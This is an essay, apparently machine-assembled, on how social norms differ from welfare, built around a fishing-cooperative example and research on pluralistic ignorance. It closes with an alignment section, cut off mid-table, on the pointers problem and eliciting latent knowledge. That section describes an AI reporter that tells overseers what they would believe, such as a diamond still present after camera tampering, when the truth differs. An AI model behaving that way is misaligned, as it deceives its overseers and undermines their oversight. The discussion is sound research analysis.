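A norm in force depends more directly on people's reactions than a person's welfare does, though it doesn't always depend on their judgements about the norm. For example, if fishers say they share equally but scold any crew that doesn't give its skipper a double share, the scolding may make the double share their norm.

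### The umpire's call

The philosopher Ásta describes another way for attitudes to make a fact. Her main example is the strike in baseball. A pitch that passes through the strike zone, an area in front of the batter, is supposed to count as a strike, but the umpire has the final word. If he calls a strike, the pitch is a strike, even if everyone else agrees that it missed the zone, though his call doesn't change where the ball went. Vaidya and Wallner (2024), in *Conferralism*, quote Ásta's definition, on which a property is conferred if an object has it "in virtue of some attitude of subjects". A full description of a conferred status includes who confers it, by what attitude or act, under what conditions, and which underlying property, if any, they are trying to detect. Ásta calls this underlying property the base property. For a strike, it is the path of the ball. Vaidya and Wallner think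 money may have none. They also note that since the arrival of video review, a team of officials may have the final word instead of one umpire.

VanKammen and Rea summarise in *A Dilemma for Conferralism* how Ásta distinguishes her view from two others. On an account like Searle's, the ball's path is what counts as a strike in a game, so an umpire who gets the path wrong gets the strike wrong too. On a response-dependence account, as Ásta understands it, the pitch causes the umpire to call a strike, much as a foul smell causes nausea. She thinks a strike depends on whether the umpire takes the ball to have passed through the strike zone, not on whether it did, and that the ball's path needn't cause his call.

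Fans do complain about bad calls, though. NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect* takes this as support for the opposite view, that umpires only report facts that don't depend on them. In 2010 the umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe with two outs in the last inning, which denied the pitcher Armando Galarraga a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. Commentators said Joyce was wrong. *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong* (2015) treats the case as a version of the Euthyphro question. On Ásta's account, both sides can have a point, because the call could be a poor attempt to detect what happened and still make the runner safe.

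Suppose the cooperative's doctor certifies which fishers are fit to go to sea, and he misses one woman's heart disease. His certificate gives her the status "fit for sea", and the others can rightly say that it is her turn to go out. But the certificate has no effect on her heart.

The norm of equal sharing isn't quite like the certificate either. VanKammen and Rea point out that an umpire gets his authority from the league, which has authority only because players, fans and umpires recognise it. They argue that Ásta must either accept a circle, in which each party's authority comes from the others, or allow that some authority is not conferred, which weakens the case that social properties in general are conferred. Whatever the best reply, the fishers don't seem to need anyone's authorisation to hold one another to equal shares. Their norm is more like the rule that gives umpires the final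 word than like any particular call.

### Theories of welfare

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. According to hedonism, a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. According to desire theories, it is the fulfilment of her desires. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for her even if she doesn't want or enjoy them. Clark's *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* adds theories on which a person's own judgement of her life is decisive. On a life-satisfaction theory, she is doing well if she judges that her life is going well. L.W. Sumner also requires that her satisfaction not rest on a fundamental mistake, as it would if she were happy only because she wrongly believed that her husband adored her.

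The table compares these theories with a norm in force, on the accounts that define norms by members' attitudes.

| | Whose attitudes make it so? | Can those people be wrong about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare: hedonism | the person's own feelings | yes, for example about what she will enjoy |
| Welfare: life satisfaction | her own judgement | hardly, when she makes it |
| Welfare: Sumner | her own judgement, if it rests on no fundamental mistake | yes, if something she relies on is false |
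| Welfare: desire theories | her own desires | yes, she can think they are fulfilled when they aren't |
| Welfare: objective lists | nobody's, as a rule | everyone can be wrong |
| Norm in force | the group's | one member easily, the whole group only within the limits Thomasson describes |

Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, shows how a person could be wrong about whether her desires are fulfilled. The machine gives people any experiences they like, and they don't know they are on it. Someone who wants to write a great novel has the experience of writing one, but she hasn't written it, so her desire is unfulfilled, whatever she believes. According to hedonism, her life may still be going very well.

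The Euthyphro question also arises about a person's own attitudes. Is writing a novel good for her because she wants to do it, or does she want to because she thinks it is good? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Aristotle that desire follows opinion, and presents this as an objection to desire theories of welfare. If that is right, even her own desires are only evidence of what is good for her.

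The first five rows of the table don't include neighbours' opinions of how a person is doing. Clark describes a range of views about who knows a person's welfare best. At one end, she can't be wrong about it, just as she can't be wrong about being in pain. At the other, only other people can know it, as if it were a spot of paint on her forehead that she can't see. Even on that view, other people's opinions don't determine her welfare.

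### If everyone changed their mind

Suppose that overnight all 100 fishers come to think that skippers deserve double shares, expect one another to act on this, and start criticising anyone who doesn't. Double shares are then the norm in force. If the fishers instead all came to think that going hungry is good for winter crews, the crews would be as hungry as before, and no better off unless the new belief changed how they felt or what they wanted.

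Yates quotes a similar remark about morality by Simon Blackburn. If everyone came to think that maltreating animals was permissible, Blackburn says, it would still not be permissible, and the change would only mean that "everyone has deteriorated". People who think that values depend on our responses can avoid this objection by tying values to the responses people actually have now. On the same approach to colour, if surgeons changed everyone's eyes so that grass looked red, grass would still be green, because its colour would depend on how it looked to people before the operation. Peter Railton doubts that this approach is right for value. He imagines a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. If value depends on our present responses, those people must be blind to the value of kinship. Railton thinks it makes more sense to say that morality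 has changed.

A norm in force changes when the group's responses do, so it shouldn't be tied to their past responses. Last year's expectations are evidence about last year's norm. On a desire theory, one person's welfare can change in a similar way. If Ann, one of the fishers, stops wanting to be a skipper, becoming one may no longer be good for her. So an opinion poll can't separate norms from welfare if its only question is whether the fact would change if everyone's attitudes did, because "everyone" includes Ann. The question has to be whether the fact would change if everyone's attitudes except hers did.

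### A village that is unanimous and wrong

Suppose every fisher in the cooperative dreads going to sea but hides it, and each believes that the other 99 love the life. None of these beliefs makes anyone happier. On any of the theories above, the fishers are still badly off unless something else in their lives makes up for the dread.

On Bicchieri's account, however, the same pattern of error can help sustain a norm. Equal sharing can be the norm among fishers who all privately reject it, partly because each wrongly believes the others think people ought to share.

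The question is harder when the person concerned agrees with the others. Suppose that Ann works long hours, has no close friends and has never learned to read, and that all 100 fishers, Ann included, think she is thriving. On a life-satisfaction theory, she is thriving, but only because she judges that she is, and the other 99 fishers' opinions make no difference. On hedonism, whether she is thriving depends on how she feels. On an objective list theory that includes knowledge and friendship, all 100 are wrong.

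Many people find this last verdict elitist. One response is the resonance constraint, under which nothing can make a person better off unless she has some positive attitude towards it, or would if she were informed and rational. This gives Ann, but not the other 99, a kind of veto.

### Misjudging one's own happiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. He can remain a monk, or work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those other lives would be like, so he stays. He may well be choosing the worse life for himself, and an old friend who has seen life inside and outside the monastery might know it.

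A hedonist can say that the monk has mispredicted his feelings. Some desire theorists say instead that the best life for him is the one he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. Like Wright's appeal to judgements under the best conditions, this theory risks being trivial, and it is trivial if "knew all the relevant facts" means "knew enough to choose what is good for him". Also, according to the encyclopedia entry, a genuine desire theory requires that a person actually have a desire before its fulfilment can benefit him. If gardening would be good for the monk even while he has no wish to do it, then it is good for him whatever he wants, as on an objective-list theory, and his hypothetical desires only help us discover this.

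A person can be as wrong about a norm as the monk is about his prospects. A newcomer may think, for example, that the cooperative pays by seniority. Only the people whose attitudes make the norm, or someone who has observed them, can correct her. But the friend who corrects the monk has no authority on the monk's future beyond what he may know about gardening.

### Learning to want less

Some people accept deprivation because they have never known anything better. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Serene Khader uses the term for cases in which people perpetuate, or are content with, their own oppression and deprivation. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, observed that someone hungry, ill and without shelter could still score well on happiness or desire fulfilment if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". He therefore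 rejected happiness and desire as measures of well-being.

Desire theorists can answer by being stricter about which desires count, for example by including only those a person would have with better information. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* argues that this makes policymakers more likely to override what people actually want. Khader similarly worries that if we define adaptive preferences as a failure of autonomy, we are especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She suggests defining them by reference to well-being, while leaving room for different cultures' conceptions of it. Clark distinguishes between two kinds of authority. Outsiders may sometimes know better than a woman what is good for her, but it doesn't follow that they should decide for her.

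A deprived person's welfare still differs from a norm when other people's opinions have shaped what she wants. Suppose Ann's neighbours have always thought that winter crews should eat last, and she has learned to be content with very little. On a desire theory, their opinions have affected how well she is doing by causing her to have certain desires. If she had acquired the same desires during years alone on an island, a desire theorist would have to count their fulfilment in the same way. But a norm can't exist without the group, because the members' attitudes are part of the norm, whatever caused them.

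### Short shares

In the last kind of case, a person's welfare depends partly on the norm itself. Suppose the norm entitles each fisher to 10 kg, and the man at the scales cheats Ann by giving her 9. As a newcomer in another harbour, where everyone accepts that newcomers get 9 kg, she might receive the same amount of fish without being cheated.

Whether she is worse off in the first harbour, apart from any difference in what the fish can buy, depends on the theory of welfare. On hedonism, she is worse off only if she feels worse, perhaps because she finds out or because the man treats her coldly. On a desire theory, she is worse off if she wants others to treat her as an equal, even if she never discovers the trick. On an objective-list theory, she is worse off if respect is on the list. In the last two cases, the fishers' attitudes are part of what makes short weight an insult, and the insult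 is itself part of what is bad for her.

A person's welfare also differs from some conferred statuses. VanKammen and Rea point out that pupils can make someone an outcast just by never speaking to her or including her, even if nobody thinks of her as an outcast. Her being an outcast consists in other people's attitudes and omissions, and it is very likely bad for her. But whether it is bad for her, and how bad, is a separate question. Her schoolmates could all be wrong in believing that she likes being alone.

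A norm can harm people who get exactly what it allots. If everyone in the cooperative accepts a norm that allots a winter fisher 10 kg, then 10 kg can be her fair share by that norm, but whether it is enough to feed her children doesn't depend on what anyone accepts. Critics of strict conventionalism can count such harm as a reason to call the norm unfair.

Other people's attitudes can be part of what is good or bad for someone. But on most accounts of welfare and of norms, their beliefs about her welfare are only evidence of it, whereas their beliefs about a norm are part of the norm. One clear exception on the welfare side is that if Ann wants her neighbours to think she is thriving, then on a simple desire theory their thinking so makes her a little better off. On the norm side, Westra and Andrews hold that other people's beliefs matter only through what people do. The difference between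 welfare and norms matters for any system that can influence opinion. Persuading the whole cooperative that Ann is thriving would leave her as hungry as before, but persuading it that people expect skippers to get double could be enough to change the norm.

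## How often people misjudge their own group's norms

The fishers in pattern B all share their catch, and each of the 80 doubters thinks that hardly anyone else has doubts. Researchers have found real groups like this, from university campuses to whole countries. They can measure the gap between what people think and what they think others think, whichever definition of a norm is right.

### Asking people, and paying them to guess

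The most direct way to measure misjudgment is to ask each member two questions in private: "Do you think people ought to share equally?" and "How many of the 100 members think so?" The first answer is a first-order belief and the second is a second-order belief. If 20 people say yes and the average guess is 80, the group has misjudged itself badly. Researchers often pay for accurate guesses, but they can't pay for honest answers to the first question because only the respondent knows whether her answer is honest.

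The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber proposed another method in 2013. People read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating matches the one that other participants gave most often, which gives them a reason to report what they expect others to say rather than their own opinion.

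Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used this method to study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated the eleven ways to split £10 in whole pounds between a "dictator", who decides, and a recipient, who has no say. Half read that the dictator chose the split herself, and half that she had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants earned an extra 50p for a matching rating.

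The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups, but people rated eight of the eleven splits lower when the model chose them. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), the largest drop was 0.21, for giving the recipient £4, and the rating of the equal split dropped by 0.20. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They found it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's when the offer was more than half the money. They didn't judge a model that rejected offers on someone's behalf any differently from a person who did so.

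In pattern B, Krupka and Weber's method would make the cooperative look united. Each fisher thinks most of the others approve of sharing, so she rates it as very appropriate, whatever she thinks of it herself. All 100 give that rating and get the bonus, as they would in pattern A. The method measures second-order beliefs and how far people agree in them. That is most of what a researcher needs on Bicchieri's account of norms, but on Brennan and colleagues' account she also needs to know what people privately think. Similarly, the British ratings show what people expect others to find appropriate when a language model divides money, and a survey of private opinions might give a different result.

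### Students, husbands and taxpayers

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published one of the best-known studies of misperceived norms in 1993. They asked 132 Princeton undergraduates to rate, on a scale from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable the average undergraduate was. Students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average, and the average student's at 7.0. If they had judged one another correctly, the two numbers would have been about the same. Being comfortable with something isn't quite the same as approving of it, but it seems close enough to suggest that students overestimated how much their peers approved of heavy drinking.

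Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a norm with larger consequences in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives could take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. Each man said privately whether he thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. Although 87% had agreed, roughly three quarters of the men guessed too low. These men resemble the supporters of equal sharing in pattern C, who think they are nearly alone.

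The largest study of this kind, published in 2024, is about climate change. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of 100 people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was too low in every country.

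That question was about what people would do, so the guesses are closer to empirical expectations than to normative ones. The survey also found that 86% thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, which is a first-order belief, but respondents weren't asked to guess that figure. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber came closer to measuring approval in 2022, when they asked 6,119 Americans about four climate policies. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported these policies, but the average guesses of that support were between 37% and 43%.

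People may also overstate their own willingness to pay. If some of the 69% wouldn't really pay, the guess of 43% could be closer to the truth than the survey result. The same gap would appear whether people misjudged their compatriots or overstated their own willingness.

### Patterns across many studies

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) covers 81 papers with 434 measured beliefs and over a million observations. Bursztyn and Yang counted a person as correct if her guess was within half a standard deviation of the truth. More than half of the people were correct for only 20% of the beliefs, and more than three quarters were wrong for over 30% of them.

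Those figures don't show how common pluralistic ignorance is. If half the fishers guess far too high and the other half far too low, everyone is wrong but the average guess may be exactly right. The direction of the errors is more informative, and Bursztyn and Yang found that people usually err in the same direction. For about 80% of the beliefs, at least 1.5 times as many people were on one side of the truth as on the other. For almost half, the ratio was at least 2.5.

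The collection also includes many beliefs about outsiders, and some beliefs, such as those about income and the number of immigrants, that have little to do with norms. People were more accurate about their own group than about outsiders. That comparison covers only eight papers, five of them about Democrats and Republicans, but it suggests that the overall figures overstate how badly people misjudge their own group's norms.

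People's guesses about their own group also tend to match their own views. In a study of Swiss students, for example, whether a student gave to a charitable fund correlated at 0.38 with the share of other students they thought had given. This pattern, called false consensus, is common in these data, and people are also often wrong about the average.

Two of Bursztyn and Yang's warnings apply to any estimate of how often people misjudge their group's norms. Researchers may publish a study because it found a misperception, so groups that judge accurately may be missing from the published studies. And where an opinion carries a stigma, what people say about others may be closer to the truth than what they say about themselves. The Saudi study found that the second problem wasn't major there, but a study of social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic found that it was.

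### Fairness and redistribution

There is little direct evidence on how often people misjudge their group's fairness norms. The cross-country study by Almås and colleagues measured only what people themselves consider fair, and experiments with Krupka and Weber's method measure only what people think others consider appropriate. To compare the two, a survey on the scale of the climate study would have to ask the same people both questions about the same division.

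Some research comes close to measuring how often people misjudge their own group's fairness norms. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (Lin, 2026) cites several experiments that measured both people's own standards and their beliefs about others' standards, and found the two to be related but distinct. Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt asked 2,212 Americans to fill in a questionnaire about moral concerns, including fairness, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. People were right about the direction of the differences between the two camps but exaggerated their size, even when describing their own camp. This shows that people can misjudge how much their political allies care about fairness in general, but not that they misjudge a specific rule, such as one for dividing fish.

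There is more evidence about what people expect others to do. Bursztyn and Yang's collection includes beliefs about donations in Peru, tax evasion in Uruguay and contributions to village projects in Liberia. PsyPost describes experiments in which people could cheat for money, sometimes at a partner's expense, and estimated how many of their peers would cheat. Across 31 comparisons, participants overestimated cheating by an average of 13.6 percentage points. If people also underestimate how fairly their neighbours behave, fairness norms may be weaker than they would be if people knew the truth. But people can overestimate how many others cheat and still know that nearly everyone disapproves of cheating.

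### Why the mistakes last

People who live together can still misjudge what their neighbours think. A doubter in B mostly sees other people pooling their fish, which looks like conviction, and her own pooling adds to the evidence that misleads them.

Enforcement makes support for a norm look stronger. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy tested this in 2009 with a wine tasting and an exercise in judging an academic text. People who had gone along with the group's opinion under pressure later criticised a lone dissenter in public. The researchers call this false enforcement, and think people do it to show that their own conformity is sincere. In a third experiment, observers took enforcement as a sign of sincere support. So a fisher who scolds a neighbour for hiding fish may doubt the rule too, but the neighbour will probably think she believes in it.

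People can also adopt a view they wrongly attributed to others. Prentice and Miller followed a group of students over one term and found that the men's attitudes to drinking moved towards what they thought the norm was, while the women's didn't. If everyone in B changed as the men did, the cooperative would turn into A, and the false belief that most fishers accept equal sharing would become true.

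The economist Timur Kuran gave a different account of hidden opinion in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He defines preference falsification as expressing, under social pressure, a preference that isn't one's own. In his model, people decide what to say in public by weighing the effect on their reputation against the satisfaction of speaking their minds. Those who care most about speaking their minds do so first. Each person who speaks out reduces the risk to the next person's reputation, and support for the old order can collapse within weeks, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

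Small differences can decide whether private opposition becomes open protest. Suppose ten fishers dislike equal sharing, and each will object openly once a certain number of the others have. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first fisher objects without waiting for anyone, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have objected. If the second fisher's number were 2 instead of 1, the first would still object, but nobody would follow. Before the first objection, both groups would be equally silent, and a secret ballot would show ten opponents in each.

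Ross and Wang (2025) complain in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* that writers on norms often confuse Kuran's idea of preference falsification with pluralistic ignorance. Someone who falsifies her preferences knows what she thinks and says something else. A student who is wrong about how much others drink may hide nothing, and may have no opinion about how much people ought to drink. She is trying to drink a normal amount but is mistaken about what that amount is.

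Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can each occur without the other. If an armed gang makes the fishers share, and they all complain about it to each other at home, they falsify their preferences in front of the gang but know what the other fishers think. The student drinker may suffer from pluralistic ignorance without falsifying any preference. Both conditions apply to the doubters in B, because they hide their opinion of the rule and think that their neighbours aren't hiding anything.

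The distinction between preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance matters most for predicting change. According to Ross and Wang, a norm that rests on preference falsification tends to collapse suddenly, because people already hold the other opinion and are only waiting until it is safe to express it. Where there is only pluralistic ignorance, change is usually slow and patchy, since people have to learn the facts and adjust their habits. They cite a 2018 report that heavy drinking among American students had gradually declined along with students' estimates of it, though the estimates were still wrong. Bicchieri would object to part of this, because she thinks pluralistic ignorance involves mistaken normative expectations as well as mistaken ideas of what people do.

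Ross and Wang also doubt that people always have a "true" private opinion to uncover. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs and preferences to people, including ourselves, to make sense of what they do and to coordinate with them. On this view, a man who praises a rule at the harbour and curses it among friends expresses different preferences in different circles, and neither has to be his real one. This is a reason not to assume that anonymous survey answers reveal what people really think. But people can still be wrong about how others will answer. If everyone predicts that 80 fishers will vote for equal sharing in a secret ballot and only 20 do, the prediction was wrong, whatever the votes reveal about the voters.

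### Is the mistake irrational?

People in a state of pluralistic ignorance seem to reason badly. A doubter in B pools her fish without believing in the rule, so she knows from her own case that someone can do that. If she still concludes that her neighbours pool out of conviction, she explains the same behaviour one way for herself and another way for them.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this more exact. Suppose that, before she has seen anything, she thinks there is an even chance that any given neighbour accepts the rule. Supporters always pool, and she thinks that a fraction q of doubters pool as well. Once she sees the neighbour pooling, the probability that he accepts the rule should be

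0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q).

To think that 80% of her neighbours accept the rule, she has to set q at a quarter, assuming that three in four doubters would keep their fish. But the only doubter she knows of is herself, and she pools. If she assumed that all doubters pool, q would be 1 and she would learn nothing from seeing her neighbours pool, so her estimate should stay at 50%.

Some evidence suggests that people make this kind of mistake. In 1987, Miller and Cathy McFarland reported that people tend to think they have more of the traits that inhibit them socially, such as shyness, than others do. If people see themselves as unusually timid, it is natural for them to think that others act from conviction. But most people can't be more timid than the typical person, so on average their belief that they are unusually timid must be wrong.

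Jens Christian Bjerring, Jens Ulrik Hansen and Nikolaj Pedersen argue in *On the Rationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2014) that pluralistic ignorance can arise among perfectly rational people. A fisher may have good evidence for the false conclusion that her neighbours support equal sharing. Her own doubts are only one case in 100. She may have often heard her neighbours praise the rule and seen them scold people who broke it, and she can reasonably think that few doubters would go that far. She also can't easily check her conclusion, because asking around would reveal her doubts.

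In Lin's model, a whole group can misjudge itself in the same direction even if nobody commits a fallacy. Each member forms a view of what is appropriate by combining a common starting assumption, such as the traditional view, with a private impression that may be inaccurate. Suppose the question is what percentage of a windfall one ought to give to a partner. The starting assumption is 40, and people trust it as much as their own impression. Circumstances have changed, and the average impression is now 60.

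1. Each person averages the two sources, so someone with an impression of 60 thinks that 50 is appropriate. The average first-order belief is also 50.
2. To estimate what others think, she has to guess their impressions. Her best guess is her own conclusion, 50.
3. She expects the others to average that with the starting assumption, as she did, and to arrive at 45.

The average second-order belief is therefore 45, while the average person thinks 50. The group underestimates how far its opinion has moved, even though everyone has drawn the best conclusion from her own information. Lin notes an earlier experiment in which people's beliefs about others' beliefs were also closer to the starting assumption than their own beliefs were.

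The model can't explain every case, however. In the model, the average second-order belief always lies between the starting assumption and the average opinion, so the fishers in B would guess 80 when the truth is 20 only if they started from 80 or more. This could happen if nearly everyone's grandparents accepted equal sharing and opinion has changed since. Without such a tradition, a gap that large needs another explanation, such as false enforcement or a mistake about how many doubters conform.

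Both sides may therefore be right about different groups. The difference matters because better evidence should change the minds of people who reasoned well from poor evidence, but people with a biased way of reading others might explain it away.

### Telling people the truth

People who receive accurate information about others usually revise their guesses. All but one of the experiments that Bursztyn and Yang reviewed moved beliefs in the intended direction, about 40% moved them at least halfway to the truth, and none made people overshoot. This suggests that a lack of information is an important part of the problem. But large changes in behaviour appeared mostly in studies that measured it straight after the treatment, and stories and other qualitative messages tended to correct beliefs more than statistics did.

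The Saudi experiment suggests that correcting these misjudgments can change behaviour. The researchers told a random half of the men how many in their session had agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. More wives in the informed group had also been to interviews, but there was no clear difference in how many were working.

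Learning what others prefer may not be enough to change a norm if people still have a reason to follow it. Suppose ten people choose between customs X and Y, and each earns one point for every other person who makes the same choice. Eight of them also get three points for choosing Y, the other two get three points for choosing X, and all ten currently follow X. Even if everybody knows what everybody prefers, one of the eight who switches alone gains three points and loses nine. But if all eight switch together, each gets ten points instead of nine, and the other two then do better by switching too.

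Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2025), in *'Everybody's doing it'*, tested two theories of why bad norms survive. One is that nobody gains by being the only person to abandon a norm, even when everyone is fully informed. The other is that people are unsure what others want. Groups in the laboratory chose repeatedly between options, with a reward for choosing what others chose, and the researchers varied what people knew about one another's preferences. The results clearly favoured the second theory, although bad norms also persisted more when the reward for matching others was larger. In a real community, people also have to believe what they are told about others' preferences, and some of them may have enforced the norm for years.

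What people see others do may count for more than what they hear others approve of. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao ran a dictator game in which some dictators learned that most dictators in an earlier session had shared fairly, or that most had been selfish. Some learned what most people in that session had said dictators ought to do. Others received both messages, and these conflicted. When the messages conflicted, a dictator's expectations about what others did predicted her choice, while her beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for those expectations. This fits Bicchieri's theory that people follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it. It also suggests that a secret ballot might not be enough to start sharing in pattern C, where 80 fishers favour sharing and nobody shares, because the fishers would also have to see somebody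 pooling fish.

A reformer could tell the fishers either what people think or what people think others think. In Lin's model, a one-point change in the second figure has a larger effect than a one-point change in the first, and an announcement to the whole group has a larger effect than a private message. The table shows how many points a listener's estimate of the others' opinion rises when the reported average is one point higher. It assumes, as before, that people trust their own impressions as much as the starting assumption, and that the average comes from ten earlier participants.

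| Reported average | Told to one person privately | Announced to the group |
|---|---|---|
| what earlier participants thought appropriate | 0.83 | 1.81 |
| what they believed others thought appropriate | 1.67 | 3.61 |

The numbers in the second row are higher because beliefs about others' opinions stay closer to the starting assumption, so a one-point difference in them indicates a larger difference in what people have noticed. A listener who understands this corrects for it. In the windfall example, learning that earlier participants thought 50 appropriate on average, or that they believed others thought 45 appropriate, would move her estimate of her own group's opinion from 45 to about 49. The numbers in the right-hand column are higher because a listener who knows that everyone heard the announcement expects the others to change their minds too.

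Lin presents no new data, and the result depends on listeners knowing how the reported beliefs came about. Real listeners probably wouldn't make the correction. The result also assumes that the earlier participants' impressions were accurate on average. In pattern B, announcing that "the average member thinks that 80 of us accept equal sharing" would only repeat the mistake to everyone at once, while announcing that 20 members accept it would correct the mistake.

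The evidence on public announcements is mixed. In Kyrgyzstan, Anselm Hager and colleagues told women how much support there was for women taking part in politics. Attendance at community meetings rose more when the women also knew that others in the community had received the same information. However, *When public information backfires* (Luckner and colleagues, 2026) compared private and public messages about what earlier participants had judged fair, in an experiment on contributions to a common fund. The groups were heterogeneous, and members in different positions may draw different conclusions about what is fair from the same announcement.

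## Telling the norm apart from beliefs about it inside a learned model

A researcher who doubts what the fishers say in public can hold a secret ballot. Now suppose the cooperative installs an AI system to divide the catch and asks it to be fair. From examples, the system may have learned one concept of the cooperative's norm and another of what the fishers believe about the norm. When the two differ, the system's behaviour will depend on which one guides it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, face a general version of this problem when they try to direct a system at a thing itself rather than at people's beliefs about it.

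### Happy people and people who look happy

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a remote country. He would much prefer a world without it, but unless the pictures include a mass grave, he will rank the two worlds about the same. If he gives lower rankings only to worlds where graves appear in the news, the AI may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

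Wentworth wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. An AI that tricked him into thinking they were happy would not give him what he wants. But he can't observe their happiness directly. He has to infer it from things like smiles, which makes it a latent variable in his model of the world. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in some other model of the world, corresponds to a latent variable in a person's model. Sometimes nothing does, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that wanted to help couldn't make them happy, because ghosts don't exist.

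A norm is a latent variable too. Nobody sees the rule of equal sharing, only baskets of fish and the occasional scolding.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe a closely related problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan it could carry out, and picks plans that lead to good-looking video. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To detect this, engineers add a second component, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple situations in which people are confident of the answer.

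At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers as long as people aren't fooled. If a thief feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who supply the training answers make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

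In the cooperative with faulty scales, a system might infer from other evidence, such as how low each boat sits in the water, that half the shares were a kilogram short. A direct translator would report the shortfall, while a human simulator would report that the shares were equal, because anyone reading the dials would think so.

Christiano and colleagues consider only what they call narrow questions, which are about concrete things that people easily understand and have unmistakably wrong answers. "What is the norm here?" fits that description less well than a question about the weight of a basket, because the answer depends partly on what people think.

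### A detector that is right 98% of the time

Inside a learned model, the concept of a norm could easily be mistaken for the concept of what people think the norm is. Suppose that researchers collect 1,000 divisions of fish from many harbours and ask whether each follows its harbour's norm. If the harbour members' opinion is correct in 980 cases, a detector that always answers according to the norm and one that always answers according to the members' opinion will differ in only 20 cases, or 2%. The detectors' scores depend on who supplies the labels, the answers that the researchers treat as correct.

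| Source of the labels | Score of the N detector | Score of the T detector |
|---|---|---|
| someone who always knows N | 100% | 98% |
| the members themselves | 98% | 100% |
| the members, who also slip at random in 5% of cases | 93.2% | 95% |

With perfect labels, the T detector still scores 98%, which most people would call a success. With labels from the members, it scores higher than the N detector because it tracks the members' opinions. Random slips lower both scores but don't change which detector scores higher. In the third row, the N detector matches the label in 931 of the 980 ordinary cases and in only one of the other 20.

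The difference may not show up in a small random sample. If the researchers draw 100 cases at random, there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that N and T agree in all of them. If they test only on the 20 cases where N and T differ, using correct labels, the N detector scores 100% and the T detector scores 0%.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. A student who gets 98 questions out of 100 right has probably understood the subject, since people who misunderstand it tend to get more questions wrong. The same score may not show that a model has understood it.

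Better labels solve only part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider asking the person who tampered with the vault to label the examples, since he knows what he did. In the harbour, whoever bent the scales could do the same. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still be wrong about tricks no person would think of. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. A reporter could get that reward without being honest by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the video.

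Wentworth describes a more hopeful possibility in *Alignment By Default*, his 2020 essay on whether ordinary training might produce AI that shares human values. Suppose engineers take a system that has learned to predict the world and already has a simple representation of what people value, then train it further on poor, noisy data about what people want. If the data are too noisy for the system to learn how people produced them, it might score well by using the representation it already has. Wentworth says the data would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how they were collected, and that such data may not exist.

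The same could happen with norms. Fifty labels from the fishers have a 36% chance of including no case in which N and T differ, so a system that already represents N might settle on N. But a system that predicts people well probably also represents what they say about their norms, and that representation would fit the labels at least as well.

### Cases that separate them

Researchers who wanted to know which concept a model had learned could look at how it handles cases like these:

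| Case | What people believe | What is so |
|---|---|---|
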